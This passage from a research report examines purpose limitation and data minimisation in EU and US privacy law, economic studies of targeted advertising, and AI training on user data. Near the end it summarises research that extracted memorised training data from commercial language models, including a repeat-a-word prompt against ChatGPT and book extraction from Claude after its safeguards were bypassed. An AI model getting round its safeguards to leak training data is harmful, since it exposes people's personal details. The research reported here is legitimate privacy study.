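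A company also needs a legal ground for processing personal data. The GDPR offers six, and advertising businesses have relied mainly on consent, the need to perform a contract with the person, and legitimate interest. The two principles still apply when a company has a ground. Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019), in *The European Union general data protection regulation*, point out that Article 5 continues to apply after someone consents. This matters because so few people read what they agree to. Zuiderveen Borgesius distinguishes rules that empower people, such as consent, from rules that protect them whatever they agree to, and both principles belong to the second group.

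### A weather app that sells its users' locations

Suppose a weather app records each phone's position every hour to provide forecasts and rain alerts. A year later, the app holds up to 8,760 positions per user, and its owner starts selling them to an advertising company along with each phone's advertising identifier.

Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists five factors for judging whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one. This test applies when a company has neither consent for the new purpose nor a law that authorises it. A company that originally relied on consent may not be able to use the test. PANELFIT, an EU-funded project on data protection in research, treats most further purposes as incompatible in that case, because people consent only to the purposes they were told about.

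The first factor is the link between the purposes, which is weak here. Selling a user's position does not improve her forecast, though the owner can argue that advertising pays for the forecasts. An umbrella ad that the app itself shows on a wet day would be closer to the original purpose.

The next factor is context, including what users expect. When journalists found location data from more than 40,000 apps on sale, Michael Will, the head of Bavaria's data protection authority, called it a "blatant breach of trust" and contrary to what an average user would expect, according to heise online's *Location tracking is widespread*. The balance of power also counts, and it slightly helps the owner's case here, since people can switch weather apps far more easily than they can leave a social network that all their friends use.

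The nature of the data counts heavily against the sale. Location isn't one of the GDPR's special categories, but the Article 29 Working Party says it needs special protection, and a year of hourly positions can show visits to a clinic, a mosque or a lover.

The possible consequences are hard to predict because buyers may resell the data, as the trade in Gravy's and Near's records shows. This uncertainty counts against the owner. Regulators also consider distress, so the factor can weigh in a user's favour even if she loses no money.

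Safeguards are the owner's best hope, but the effective ones would remove most of what buyers pay for. Replacing names with advertising identifiers protects people a little, but buyers want the identifier because it lets them reach the same phone again. The owner could instead sell counts of phones per district, with no identifiers and no small groups, but these would be worth much less to anyone who wants to target individuals.

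So the sale almost certainly fails the test. The owner could ask for separate consent, but under Article 7 that consent is doubtful if the app won't work without it. If the app had rounded each position and deleted it after loading the forecast, the owner would have had no location data to sell. Minimisation would have prevented the misuse without anyone having to detect it.

WetterOnline, a popular German app, did something similar. In *WetterOnline sees "disproportionate effort" in complying with the GDPR* (2025), the campaign group noyb reports that the app shared users' data with hundreds of companies for advertising, and that this included very precise locations until shortly before the complaint. Some of the data ended up on open marketplaces. Users had to "consent" to some of the processing before they could use the app, according to the case file noyb (2025) published. The complaint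 concerns WetterOnline's refusal to show a user the data it held about him, so it may be decided without a ruling on whether the sharing was lawful.

In a less clear case, the Article 29 Working Party imagines a shop that delivers organic vegetables and wants to email its customers offers for organic dairy products. The shop also wants to give their names, phone numbers and purchase histories to a new butcher nearby. Both plans need the full test, and the regulators suggest that the result may differ between using the data within the company and transferring it outside.

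In two of the regulators' examples, a shop uses loyalty card purchase records for the same broad purpose, to sell more. A department store secretly predicts which customers are pregnant and sends them matching ads, which the regulators consider probably incompatible with the purpose for which the data was collected. A garden shop lets customers choose between personalised and general discounts, keeps the card valid either way, and offers a keen gardener 30% off a lawnmower. The regulators describe this as more socially acceptable. The cases differ in how much customers knew, whether they had a choice, and how intimate the inference was.

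These judgements leave companies with a lot of uncertainty. Regulators have published little guidance on the test since the GDPR took effect, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Subjects' data and GDPR*.

### Combining data: *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*

In 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, forbade Facebook to combine data from Instagram, WhatsApp and other companies' websites with users' Facebook accounts without the users' consent. Meta challenged the order, and a German court sent questions to the EU's Court of Justice, which answered in July 2023. The EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA) published the operative part of the judgment in *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023).

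The court allowed competition authorities to examine whether a dominant company breaks the GDPR, provided they cooperate with the privacy regulators. It then severely limited Meta's ability to combine data without consent.

A company can rely on a contract to justify processing personal data only if the processing is objectively indispensable to the main thing the contract provides. A shoe shop needs an address to deliver shoes, but a social network can show someone her friends' photos without knowing which shoes she looked at elsewhere.

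A company can rely on legitimate interest only if it has told users what the interest is, the processing is strictly necessary for it, and the users' rights don't outweigh it. The court held that personalised advertising couldn't justify the processing in this case. One reason, according to the law firm Matheson's *CJEU ruling on the intersection of data protection and competition law*, was that the processing was extensive and covered potentially unlimited data. The volume of data can therefore determine whether a use has a legal ground.

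The remaining option was consent. The court held that a dominant company can still obtain valid consent, but that its dominance is an important factor and it must prove people chose freely. Users must be able to refuse the extra processing without giving up the service. The company therefore has to offer an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee", and Meta soon built a business model on that wording.

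Barczentewicz argued the same month, in *The CJEU's Decision in Meta's Competition Case*, that the ruling left open whether Meta could rely on legitimate interest for personalised advertising in general. The case concerned data from Meta's other services and from outside websites, so Meta could still get a more favourable ruling on data from Facebook alone.

### Using everything for ever: *Schrems v Meta*

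Schrems's own lawsuit produced the most direct ruling on how much data platforms may use. He had received ads aimed at gay people although he hadn't told Facebook his sexual orientation. In *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (EUR-Lex, October 2024), the Court of Justice ruled that under data minimisation, a platform may not pool and analyse all the personal data it obtains for ad targeting without a time limit and without distinguishing between types of data. The ruling covers data collected on and off the platform.

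The court gave separate reasons for the two limits, quoted in Hunton's *CJEU rules that principle of minimization limits the personal data*. It found that a platform disproportionately interferes with users' rights if it stores their data for an unlimited period to target ads, or if it indiscriminately uses all the data it holds, however sensitive.

Schrems mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel in Vienna in 2019. The court held that this didn't entitle Meta to process other data about his orientation, such as his visits to outside websites, to personalise ads. In the BBC's *Meta must limit data for personalised ads*, Meta says it doesn't use special category data for this purpose.

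The judgment does not set a maximum retention period or list the permitted data. Even if a platform sets a time limit, such as deleting records after 15 years, a national court might find it disproportionate. The legal publisher Chambers' *Data protection and targeted online advertising* notes that the GDPR sets no fixed period either, so a company has to justify the one it picks.

### Bans on particular uses

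The EU's Digital Services Act has applied to online platforms generally since February 2024. It bans them from showing ads based on profiling with data that the GDPR treats as sensitive, even when users give the explicit consent that would be enough under the GDPR. In June 2024 LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers target people in the EU by LinkedIn group membership, after campaigners complained that group names could reveal sensitive traits.

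Platforms also may not show ads based on profiling to users they know with reasonable certainty to be minors. The Act doesn't oblige them to collect more data to find out who is a minor. This keeps a child protection rule from becoming a reason for more surveillance, but it also means the ban covers fewer users on a platform with poor information about age.

Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court found that Meta had made it too hard to stay on that version, because Facebook and Instagram returned users to the profiled feed. The court ordered Meta to keep the user's choice of feed.

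These rules are easier to apply than the compatibility test because nobody has to weigh five factors. They also leave big gaps. The advertising bans apply to platforms that publish what users post, such as social networks and marketplaces, but not to a typical weather app or a data broker.

The Digital Markets Act applies to a handful of companies that the European Commission has named as "gatekeepers", including Meta and Google. A gatekeeper may not combine personal data from one of its main platforms with data from its other services or from other companies, unless it offers the user a specific choice and the user consents. It also needs consent to use personal data for advertising when the data comes from the websites and apps of companies that use its services. If a user refuses, the gatekeeper may ask again for the same purpose only once a year. The Act makes much of what the Bundeskartellamt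 demanded of Facebook a general rule for gatekeepers.

### Consent or pay

Meta has repeatedly changed its legal ground for behavioural advertising since the GDPR took effect in May 2018. It first relied on its contract with users, arguing that personalised ads were part of the service. In December 2022 the Irish regulator, following a decision by the European Data Protection Board, ordered Meta to change its approach. Meta switched to legitimate interest in April 2023. Norway's regulator considered that unlawful too, and in October 2023 the Board ordered a ban on using either ground for behavioural advertising throughout the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein).

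On 6 November 2023 Meta introduced what critics call "consent or pay". Lawyers Week's *CJEU C-446/21 Schrems* records that the services stayed free only for people who agreed to the use of their data for personalised ads, while everyone else could pay for a version without them. The subscription began at €9.99 a month on the web. Meta relied on the EU Court of Justice's phrase about an appropriate fee. In April 2024 the European Data Protection Board said that large platforms would in most cases fail to get valid consent if they offered only those two options, and recommended a free alternative with less intrusive ads, such as contextual ones.

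The European Commission then fined Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act in April 2025, or $232 million according to PYMNTS's *Meta Agrees to Give EU Users More Personalized Ad Choice*. Meta took in about that much revenue every eight hours in the third quarter of 2026. By the time of the fine, Meta had cut the price and added a free option with "less personalized" ads, but the Commission warned in June 2025 that Meta might face further penalties, according to RTÉ's *Meta to offer choices on personal Facebook and Instagram ads, EU says*.

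In December 2025 Meta agreed to let EU users choose, from January 2026, between sharing all their data for fully personalised ads and sharing less for more limited personalisation, according to the European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025). The Commission called this the first such choice on Meta's social networks, which suggests that it didn't regard the earlier free option as a real one. Neither side published technical details, according to heise online's *DMA*, so outsiders can't tell whether Meta collects less data about people who choose limited personalisation or collects the same data and uses less of it to choose their ads.

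Meta also asked the EU's General Court to annul the 2023 ban, and lost on 9 December 2026. The General Court of the European Union's *Targeted advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026) explains that personalised ads weren't objectively indispensable to the two services, that Meta hadn't shown that less intrusive means would fail to achieve its interests, and that users couldn't reasonably have expected such advertising without their consent. The ban concerns data collected on Facebook and Instagram themselves, including location and reactions to ads, so the judgment largely answers the question Barczentewicz thought open in 2023. Meta can still appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Unless it wins there, consent is the only practical ground left for its behavioural ads in Europe, and the remaining argument is about what counts as a free choice.

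### The United States

In the United States, by contrast, a company may generally collect personal data unless a specific law forbids it. The main general check is the FTC's power to act against unfair or deceptive practices. Most state privacy laws require data to be reasonably necessary for the purposes the company has disclosed, so a company can collect more data by disclosing more purposes in its privacy policy.

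Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act departs from this model by tying collection to what a company reasonably needs to provide the specific product or service the customer asked for. The Act took effect in October 2025 and has applied to companies' processing since April 2026. Sensitive data, including precise location, must be strictly necessary for that product, and companies may not sell them. The Act also bans targeted advertising to people the company knows, or should know, are under 18.

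Under this rule the weather app can't broaden its purpose by rewording it, because the customer's request for a forecast sets the limit. But the Act is less clear about ordinary behavioural ads. It gives adults a right to opt out of targeted advertising, which would be odd if the limit on collection already ruled out those ads. Companies can argue that the legislature meant to allow them for people who don't object, at least with data the companies already need for the service.

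California limits the collection, use, retention and sharing of personal data to what is reasonably necessary and proportionate, judged partly by what an average consumer would expect. In July 2025 the health website Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million after the state's attorney general accused it of breaching purpose limitation, among other things. Healthline had shared article titles with advertisers that suggested the reader had a particular illness. Otherwise, California largely relies on individuals to opt out of the sale of their data. To make this easier, the state opened a single website in January 2026 where residents can tell every registered data broker to delete their records.

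Without a general privacy statute to enforce, the FTC has built rules for location data one company at a time. In January 2024 it barred the data broker X-Mode from selling data about visits to sensitive places. The same month it settled with InMarket, whose apps asked for people's location to help them earn shopping points or manage shopping lists. According to the FTC, InMarket also used the data to target ads without properly telling people, and kept it for five years. In substance, these are complaints about purpose and retention, brought under consumer protection law.

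The orders bind only the companies named in them, and the agency's view of data volume has since shifted. In December 2024 Ferguson, who soon became the agency's chairman, supported the claims that Gravy and Mobilewalla had sold precise location data without proper consent. But he dissented from the claim that Mobilewalla's practice of keeping data indefinitely was unfair in itself.

Congress has come close to passing a national minimisation rule. A House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2 in 2022, and a successor, the American Privacy Rights Act, stalled in 2024. Both would have limited data collection to what was necessary for a service the user requested or a purpose listed in the bill. They failed largely because legislators disagreed over whether federal law should override stricter state laws and whether individuals should be able to sue.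 The United States still has no general federal privacy law, and any bill pending at the end of 2026 lapses when the new Congress meets in January.

### Can a company simply choose a wide purpose?

A critic can object that purpose limitation restrains only companies that state their purposes honestly and narrowly. If Meta says it collects data to personalise its services, ads, feeds and research into new products all seem to fit that purpose.

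On paper, European regulators consider such wording too vague, but the *Schrems* ruling gives a better answer. The court treated targeted advertising as a single purpose and still found that it couldn't justify Meta indefinitely using all the personal data it had. A broad purpose therefore weakens purpose limitation, but data minimisation still limits how much data a company can use.

Requiring more precise purposes also has drawbacks. A company could list 60 exact purposes, and few people would read them. The Article 29 Working Party itself warns that long, legalistic descriptions can be counterproductive. Maryland's approach, which uses the customer's request as the standard, seems simpler for a weather app or a shoe shop, but it works less well for a social network. People who open Instagram don't ask for anything very specific, and a personalised feed may be what they came for.

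Delay weakens the European rules more than vagueness does. Schrems's group complained in May 2018 about Meta's reliance on contract to justify behavioural ads. Meta kept showing those ads during the eight and a half years before the General Court confirmed that the group was right.

### How much data is necessary?

Minimisation has no agreed unit of measurement. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* the court asked whether a company could reasonably achieve its aim "just as effectively" by less intrusive means. Taken literally, that phrase would hardly restrict an advertising platform, because deleting any record may make its ads slightly less effective.

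Allowing a small loss changes the answer completely, as it did in the tests by Leysen and colleagues. In the invented example used earlier, a recommender with 10,000 records per person scores 70 + 5 log₁₀ 10,000 = 90. The records it needs then depend on the loss a regulator tolerates:

| Tolerated loss of quality | Lowest acceptable score | Records needed per person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 10,000 |
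| 1% | 89.1 | about 6,600 |
| 2% | 88.2 | about 4,400 |
| 5% | 85.5 | about 1,300 |

The GDPR doesn't specify which row a regulator should choose. Companies can fairly complain that they can't know in advance whether they comply, and privacy campaigners can fairly object that the company will always pick the top row.

One reply is that courts often apply vague standards such as "reasonable care", and that the GDPR puts the burden of proof on the company. Meta lost in the General Court partly because it couldn't show that less intrusive means would fail. In *Schrems*, the court considered unlimited storage disproportionate even if ten-year-old clicks improve ads, so usefulness isn't the whole test. Still, a regulator that wanted predictable results could set a maximum retention period for advertising data. Any limit would be somewhat arbitrary, as speed limits are, but companies could plan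 for it and auditors could check compliance.

### Do the rules favour the largest platforms?

A news site that wants behavioural ads usually has to share its readers' data with other companies, while Meta can watch billions of people on its own apps. Rules that make sharing difficult therefore hurt the news site more, and may push advertisers towards the platforms that already hold the most data. Hoofnagle and colleagues agree that the GDPR favours companies with a direct relationship to their customers over outside advertising firms. They consider this partly intended, because the outside firms kept so much of the money that publishers received only about 40 cents of each dollar spent on online ads.

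Favouring companies that deal directly with people reduces the number of companies that hold each person's data, and the evidence on fraud and leaks was strongest for that aspect of volume. It doesn't reduce how much the largest company knows. Recent European rules partly correct for this. The Digital Markets Act restricts combining data only for gatekeepers, and the 2026 judgment covers what Meta learns on its own apps, so a large stock of first-party data no longer guarantees an easy legal ground. But a company whose apps people open every day can keep asking them for consent to new purposes, which a broker they have never heard of can hardly do.

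## What happens when tracking or targeting is cut back?

Advertising businesses have long warned that limits on tracking and targeting like Europe's would leave users with irrelevant ads, publishers with less money and small companies with fewer customers. Researchers have tested these predictions in two ways. In some experiments, a platform keeps collecting the same data, but people see no ads or ads chosen for somebody else. Other studies follow markets after the GDPR or Apple restricted the data that companies could gather.

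### Seeing other people's ads

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, had 1,810 American Facebook users install a Chrome extension on their computers. The extension recorded their activity for six weeks and then began to change what some of them saw. It hid most ads for one group. For another group, it replaced many ads with ones Facebook had chosen for other participants, keeping the number and position of ads the same.

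Each group had its own comparison group. In the comparison group for swapped ads, the software replaced each ad with itself, so any side effects, such as disabled comments, affected both groups equally. Facebook could still collect the same data as before.

Hiding ads made little difference to how long people spent on Facebook. The share of ads in what they saw fell by 82%, and their time on the site rose by about 6%, which could be due to chance. At that rate, a 10% cut in ads would increase time spent by roughly 0.7%.

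Swapping the ads sharply reduced clicks on them. Time on Facebook didn't change detectably in the first six weeks, but over the full 19 weeks it was 13% lower, or 1.7 minutes a day. Neither hiding nor swapping ads changed how much money people wanted for giving up Facebook for four weeks, although a study of this size could miss a moderate change.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues conclude that both users and Facebook may benefit from targeting. The drop in time spent on Facebook is weak evidence that users benefit, because spending less time there isn't necessarily a loss for them.

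The swapped ads also differ from what a platform would show if it couldn't use people's histories. An ad for shoes that a stranger looked at yesterday is probably a worse choice than a generally popular ad or one suited to the posts around it, so the experiment may exaggerate what users would lose. But the extension couldn't swap video ads, and the average mismatch between ads and viewers rose by only 11%, so a complete end to targeting might have a larger effect.

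The study also found evidence that Facebook may use personal data to vary how many ads people see, much as a shop might charge customers different prices. Ads made up about 13% of the average feed, but some people consistently saw more than others, and these lasting differences explained 67% of the daily variation. The share was nearly 2 percentage points lower for users whom the researchers predicted to be more sensitive to ads.

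### Nine years without ads

Facebook has kept ads out of the feeds of a random 0.5% of its users since 2013. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) used this group to test whether ads make Facebook less valuable to its users. In spring 2022, the researchers surveyed 53,083 users in 13 countries, some with ads and some without, and asked each whether they would give up Facebook for a month in exchange for a random amount between $5 and $100. A few of those who said yes later received a real offer, which gave people a reason to answer honestly.

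The researchers then estimated how the chance of refusing depends on the offer:

chance of refusing = 1 / (1 + exp(−a − b × ln(offer)))

The median user's valuation, exp(−a/b), is the offer that half of people would refuse. It was $31.95 a month without ads and $31.04 with them. The difference could easily be due to chance, since its 95% range runs from $3.06 lower with ads to $1.25 higher.

A loss of $3.06 would be a tenth of what Facebook is worth to the median user. But Facebook's revenue at the time was $3.18 per user per month worldwide, so the result doesn't rule out that the median user lost nearly as much from ads as Facebook earned from an average user. Facebook earned more in the richer regions that supplied most of the sample, with $5.12 in Europe and $16.10 in the United States and Canada.

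People with ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than people without them, but valued it about as much. In both experiments, time spent changed while the measured value did not, which is a reason not to treat time spent as a measure of benefit.

Four of the seven researchers worked for Meta and had a financial interest in it. A fifth had worked there during the research, and the other two had received unrestricted gifts from the company. The researchers registered the survey in advance. They acknowledge that they varied only whether people saw ads, not what data Meta used to choose the ads.

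The experiment provides limited evidence about whether collecting data causes harm, because Facebook presumably recorded the activity of both groups. Any harm from holding those records would then affect people with and without ads alike, so it would not appear in the difference between the two groups' valuations.

### Do targeted ads lead to good purchases?

A click shows that an ad interested someone, but the product may still be a bad buy. In *Behavioral advertising and consumer welfare* (2022), Schnadower Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti asked 487 people to browse websites that often carry behavioural ads and save the ads they saw. The researchers then searched online for competing products and showed each participant the advertised products, the competing ones and some random ones.

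Sellers in the ads tended to be of lower quality than those in search results, and charged more even for identical products. Jiang reports in *Discussion “Behavioral Advertising and Consumer Welfare”* that products in the ads cost 8.5% more on average than comparable ones from search. In a second study a year later, the gap was 25%, and sellers with the lowest quality rating, F, were significantly more common in the ads.

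People found the advertised products more relevant than random ones. But Schnadower Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti (2024) report in *Behavioral Advertising and Consumer Welfare* that this advantage disappeared in the second study once they accounted for participants' earlier searches. Many of the ads may simply have reached people who were already shopping for the product and could have found a better offer themselves.

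The ads introduced people to smaller and less familiar sellers, while a few large companies dominated the search results. Someone may reasonably pay more to buy from a small shop.

The studies also can't show that behavioural data caused the higher prices, because they compared ads with search results, not behavioural ads with contextual ones. A shoe shop with high prices might advertise just as heavily next to an article on marathon training. The results cover ads on ordinary websites in desktop Chrome and may not apply to Facebook or phones.

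An experiment at the American furniture retailer Wayfair found that personal data led to better purchases. *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* (Korganbekova and Zuber, 2024) compared personalised product rankings with lists of bestsellers for 9 million customers over two years. Customers with personalised rankings were 10% less likely to return what they bought and 2.3% more likely to buy again in the same category. Zuber works for Wayfair. Browsing data may help people find suitable furniture within one shop while also helping expensive shops target them with ads across the web.

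Studies of ad-blockers disagree too. *The Welfare Effects of Ad-Blocking* (Lin, Cheyre and Acquisti, 2024) reports a preliminary experiment in which people who removed their ad-blockers had a worse time online and were less satisfied with recent purchases. Vilma Todri found that American consumers spent less after installing an ad-blocker, especially on brands new to them. As with Alibaba's lost sales, lower spending doesn't show whether people were worse off. Ad-blockers often stop tracking as well as ads, so these studies can't separate the effects of the two.

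A trial now under way should better separate the effects of targeting from the effects of seeing ads at all. *Advertising and the Cost of Search* (Acquisti, Cheyre and Firullo, 2026) describes a plan to assign 1,200 Americans to three months with no display ads, contextual ads only, or the usual targeted ads. The researchers will measure how long people take to get from looking for a product to buying it, and how satisfied they are afterwards. The trial runs until May 2027, and no results have been published.

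The trial will detect only large effects on purchases. About 7.1% of shopping sessions in the group without ads end in a purchase, and the researchers expect to detect a difference only if it reaches about 2.9 percentage points, or 40% of that rate. *Experience and the Demand for Ad Personalization* (Farronato, 2026) describes another trial, which switches ad personalisation on or off at Google, Meta and Amazon. No results have been posted for either trial.

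### What happened after the GDPR

These experiments change the ads a few people see while the rest of the market stays the same, whereas a law changes the market for everyone, and companies respond. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites and found that the number of outside technology companies on each site, such as advertising and analytics firms, fell by 15% for EU visitors in the week after the GDPR took effect. Market concentration among those companies rose by 17%.

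Concentration can rise even if the largest company gets no new data. Suppose a website sends data to Google and four small companies, all with equal market shares. The usual concentration index is the sum of the squared shares, or 5 × 0.2² = 0.20. If the website drops two of the small companies and the remaining three have equal shares, the index rises to 3 × (1/3)² = 0.33. Google still has the same data about the site's readers, but two fewer companies have a copy. This is worse for competition but better for the readers, at least if the risk of fraud and leaks depends on how many companies hold their data.

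By the end of 2018, both the number of outside companies and their concentration had roughly returned to their earlier levels, although some effect remained among advertising companies.

Other studies found larger losses. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and found that about a third left because of the GDPR, while new app launches fell by half. Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver found that recorded page views and online sales from EU users fell by about 12% across more than 1,000 companies. Part of that drop was only in the records, because the software stopped counting people who refused consent.

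By contrast, Schnadower Mustri and colleagues cite a study that found no significant effect on the amount or quality of content on EU news and media sites. Apps and news sites may have responded differently. Many of the apps that disappeared may have had few users, so losing a third of apps need not mean a similar loss to the public. But Janssen and colleagues argue that some of the apps that never appeared would have become popular.

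### How much do publishers lose?

Estimates of what tracking is worth to publishers range from almost nothing to about half of their advertising income. Veronica Marotta, Vibhanshu Abhishek and Alessandro Acquisti (2019) studied millions of ad sales at one American media company and found that it earned about 4% more when a reader's cookie was available. The same year, Google reported that when it experimentally disabled other companies' cookies for a random group of users, the 500 largest publishers earned 52% less on average from showing ads to that group.

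Google's experiment assigned users at random, which makes its comparison more reliable, but Google had a commercial interest in the result. Neither study shows what would happen if every reader's cookies disappeared, because advertisers could still spend their money on readers who had them.

Suppose advertisers have $1,000 to spend on 100,000 readers and will pay twice as much for a reader with a cookie. If half the readers have cookies, advertisers pay $13.33 per thousand for them and $6.67 per thousand for the others. Researchers running an experiment would correctly conclude that losing a cookie halves a reader's value. But if nobody had a cookie and advertisers still spent the $1,000, every thousand readers would bring in $10, and publishers as a group would lose nothing. If advertisers instead moved a third of the budget to Meta, publishers would lose a third of their income.

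The estimates therefore matter less than whether advertisers would keep spending on publishers' sites. That depends partly on whether the rule also limits how the largest platforms use their own data.

### Who gains from tracking?

Moradi and colleagues conclude from their review of the economic research that the industry's case against regulation is poorly supported. They point out that most studies measure the short-run cost to a particular group and ignore how the gains are shared. Their example is a golf equipment shop that once advertised in golf magazines and competed for their readers mainly with other golf businesses. Tracking lets the shop find golfers on any website, but car makers and cooking schools can now bid for the same people, which may raise the price of reaching them. The magazines also lose out, because advertisers no longer need them to find golfers.

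Moradi and colleagues argue that most of the gain goes to intermediaries, citing the US government's allegation that Google keeps on average more than 30% of the advertising money that passes through its technology. They also argue that online markets adapted to the GDPR and Apple's policy without lasting damage to free services.

Defenders of targeted advertising reply that limits on tracking would hurt small businesses. *Benefits of Tailored Advertising*, from the American advertising industry group NAI, cites a survey in which 70% of small businesses said they invested in tailored ads. That shows how common such ads are, but not what the businesses would lose without them.

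Better evidence comes from people who have worked with Meta's data. In *The FTC, Consumer Data Collection, and the Future of Online Advertising*, LaMontagne reports that Nils Wernerfelt told an FTC workshop in February 2026 that Apple's restrictions had raised the median advertiser's cost of gaining a customer by 37%. An early version of Wernerfelt's experiment on offsite data gave the same figure, so it may be an estimate from that experiment rather than a measurement of the policy's effect. LaMontagne, writing for an MIT institute where Acquisti leads research, objects that the advertisers Wernerfelt studied depended heavily on Facebook.

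Wernerfelt, Meta's Daniel Deisenroth and others also studied whole markets, the kind of research Moradi and colleagues ask for. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues' summary of the study, American product markets became more concentrated and prices rose when digital advertising became less effective. If that is right, limits on tracking may raise prices even for shoppers who don't care about ads. The finding also counts against the golf example, in which tracking mainly makes advertising more expensive.

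Korganbekova and Zuber simulated how Wayfair would be affected by a rule like the one in Apple's Safari browser, which may clear a shopper's history after seven days of inactivity. In the simulation, Wayfair's predictions became nearly 50% less accurate, the benefit to customers fell from $25 to $20, and smaller sellers lost 5.6% of their revenue. Some film recommenders worked well with a week of ratings, but people often take longer than a week to choose a sofa. The simulation assumes that Wayfair wouldn't find a better way to use short histories.

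One proposal is for retailers to use internet addresses and browsing patterns to guess which customer is using a device. In a simulation, this recovers up to 56% of what customers lose when tracking is limited. But it defeats the purpose of the limit, because Wayfair could again recognise many of the people whose browsers had cleared their histories.

The argument that markets adapted has the same problem. Websites soon worked with as many outside companies as before the GDPR, so the survival of free news is weak evidence about a world with much less tracking. Apple's policy is a better test, since most iPhone users refused apps permission to track them. The review by Schnadower Mustri and colleagues cites a study that found only a negligible and temporary effect on the availability and quality of iPhone apps. Acquisti and Cheyre, two of the review's three authors, also worked on that study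 and on the one about European news sites, so each side relies partly on its own research.

Cheyre was more cautious at the FTC workshop than the review's conclusion might suggest. In his slides, collected in the FTC's *Consumer Injuries and Benefits in the Data Driven Economy*, he calls the evidence on consumers mixed and "not conclusive". Neither the claim that everyone gains from tracking nor the claim that limits do consumers no harm has good support. The evidence that limits can hurt small advertisers is stronger than the evidence that they hurt publishers or users.

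### Harms that these measures miss

Time spent and willingness to pay can reflect only what people notice. Fraud complaints fell after Apple restricted tracking, but hardly any iPhone owners could know that they had avoided a theft. A survey would also miss the harm to a woman who never saw a job ad, because she doesn't know that Facebook showed it to men instead.

A median can also fail to reflect people who care a great deal. Daniel Wood, an FTC economist, estimates in the workshop slides that the quarter of people who value privacy most account for at least half of its total value. If ads made Facebook worth $20 a month less to a quarter of users and made no difference to the rest, the average loss would be $5. But the median valuation might hardly change, especially if the affected users had valued Facebook at well above or well below $31.

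How much people seem to care also depends on what researchers ask. Avinash Collis, who worked on the no-ads experiment, presented a study in which the median person wanted $750 for their social media data and a quarter wanted more than $10,000. In another of his studies, 40% of Americans would pay to keep their data from brokers for a year, but only $25 on average. The two studies used different questions and covered different kinds of data, so neither figure can serve as a general price for privacy.

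Willingness to pay also leaves out harm to other people. The price someone asks for her own data, like Beth's in the example of the two sisters, doesn't account for what the data reveal about others. An experiment that stops tracking one person at a time can't measure what people would gain if the platform stopped tracking everyone.

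## Can the two principles govern AI models trained on user data?

Companies that hold years of people's posts and conversations now use them to train AI models, especially language models. This strains purpose limitation because people shared holiday photos with friends or asked a chatbot for a recipe, not to help build a product. The new purpose is also hard to state because the same model can write code, explain a rash or choose an ad. Its developer can't list its uses in advance, so a regulator applying the compatibility test has little to compare with the original purpose.

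Data minimisation is difficult to apply because more data usually makes a model better. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula to several hundred training runs:

error = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Doubling the data shrinks the last term by about 18%, however much data the developer already has.

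Any one person's contribution to a model's training data is tiny. Someone who has posted 100,000 words has produced about 130,000 tokens. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion, so her posts would make up roughly one part in 115 million. A model never needs one particular person's posts, but it may need everyone's, and the GDPR doesn't settle which of the two a regulator should consider.

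### Who trains on posts and chats?

For *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default. The table gives the terms that some large companies had announced by the end of 2025.

| Company | What it trains on | How to refuse |
|---|---|---|
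| OpenAI | ChatGPT conversations on personal accounts | Turn off a setting |
| Google | Conversations with Gemini | Turn off the saving of activity |
| Anthropic | Claude conversations on personal accounts | Turn off a setting |
| Meta | Adults' public posts and comments, and their questions to Meta AI | In the EU, submit an objection form |
| LinkedIn | Profiles and public posts, but not private messages | Turn off a setting |
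| X | Public posts and conversations with its chatbot, Grok | Turn off a setting |

These opt-outs have limits. Anthropic told users that switching the setting off wouldn't affect models it had already trained. A person can't opt out of what her friends write about her, and whether she can opt out at all can depend on where she lives. A Meta executive told an Australian Senate inquiry in 2024 that the company had used adults' public posts going back to 2007, and that Australians didn't have the opt-out that Europeans had.

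OpenAI, Google and Anthropic give business customers better terms by not training on their data by default, presumably because a company won't put its contracts into a chatbot that might be trained on them.

### What a model memorises

During training, software repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters so that it better predicts the next token. When a passage appears many times in the training data, the model may be able to reproduce it word for word, which researchers call memorisation.

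Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually produced other text, some of it copied from its training data. For about $200, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages, and 16.9% of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal details, such as phone numbers and email addresses.

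Later models can reproduce far longer texts. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues gave commercial models the opening of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards, and 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro without having to bypass safeguards. They recovered only 4% from GPT-4.1.

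How readily a model reproduces a famous novel is a poor guide to how readily it would reproduce an old Facebook post, because the web contains many copies of the novel. Kandpal and colleagues found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks* (2022) that if one passage appeared ten times in the training data and another appeared once, models generated the first about 1,000 times as often.

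Models also lack the room to store most of what they train on. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. For the version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, that would be:

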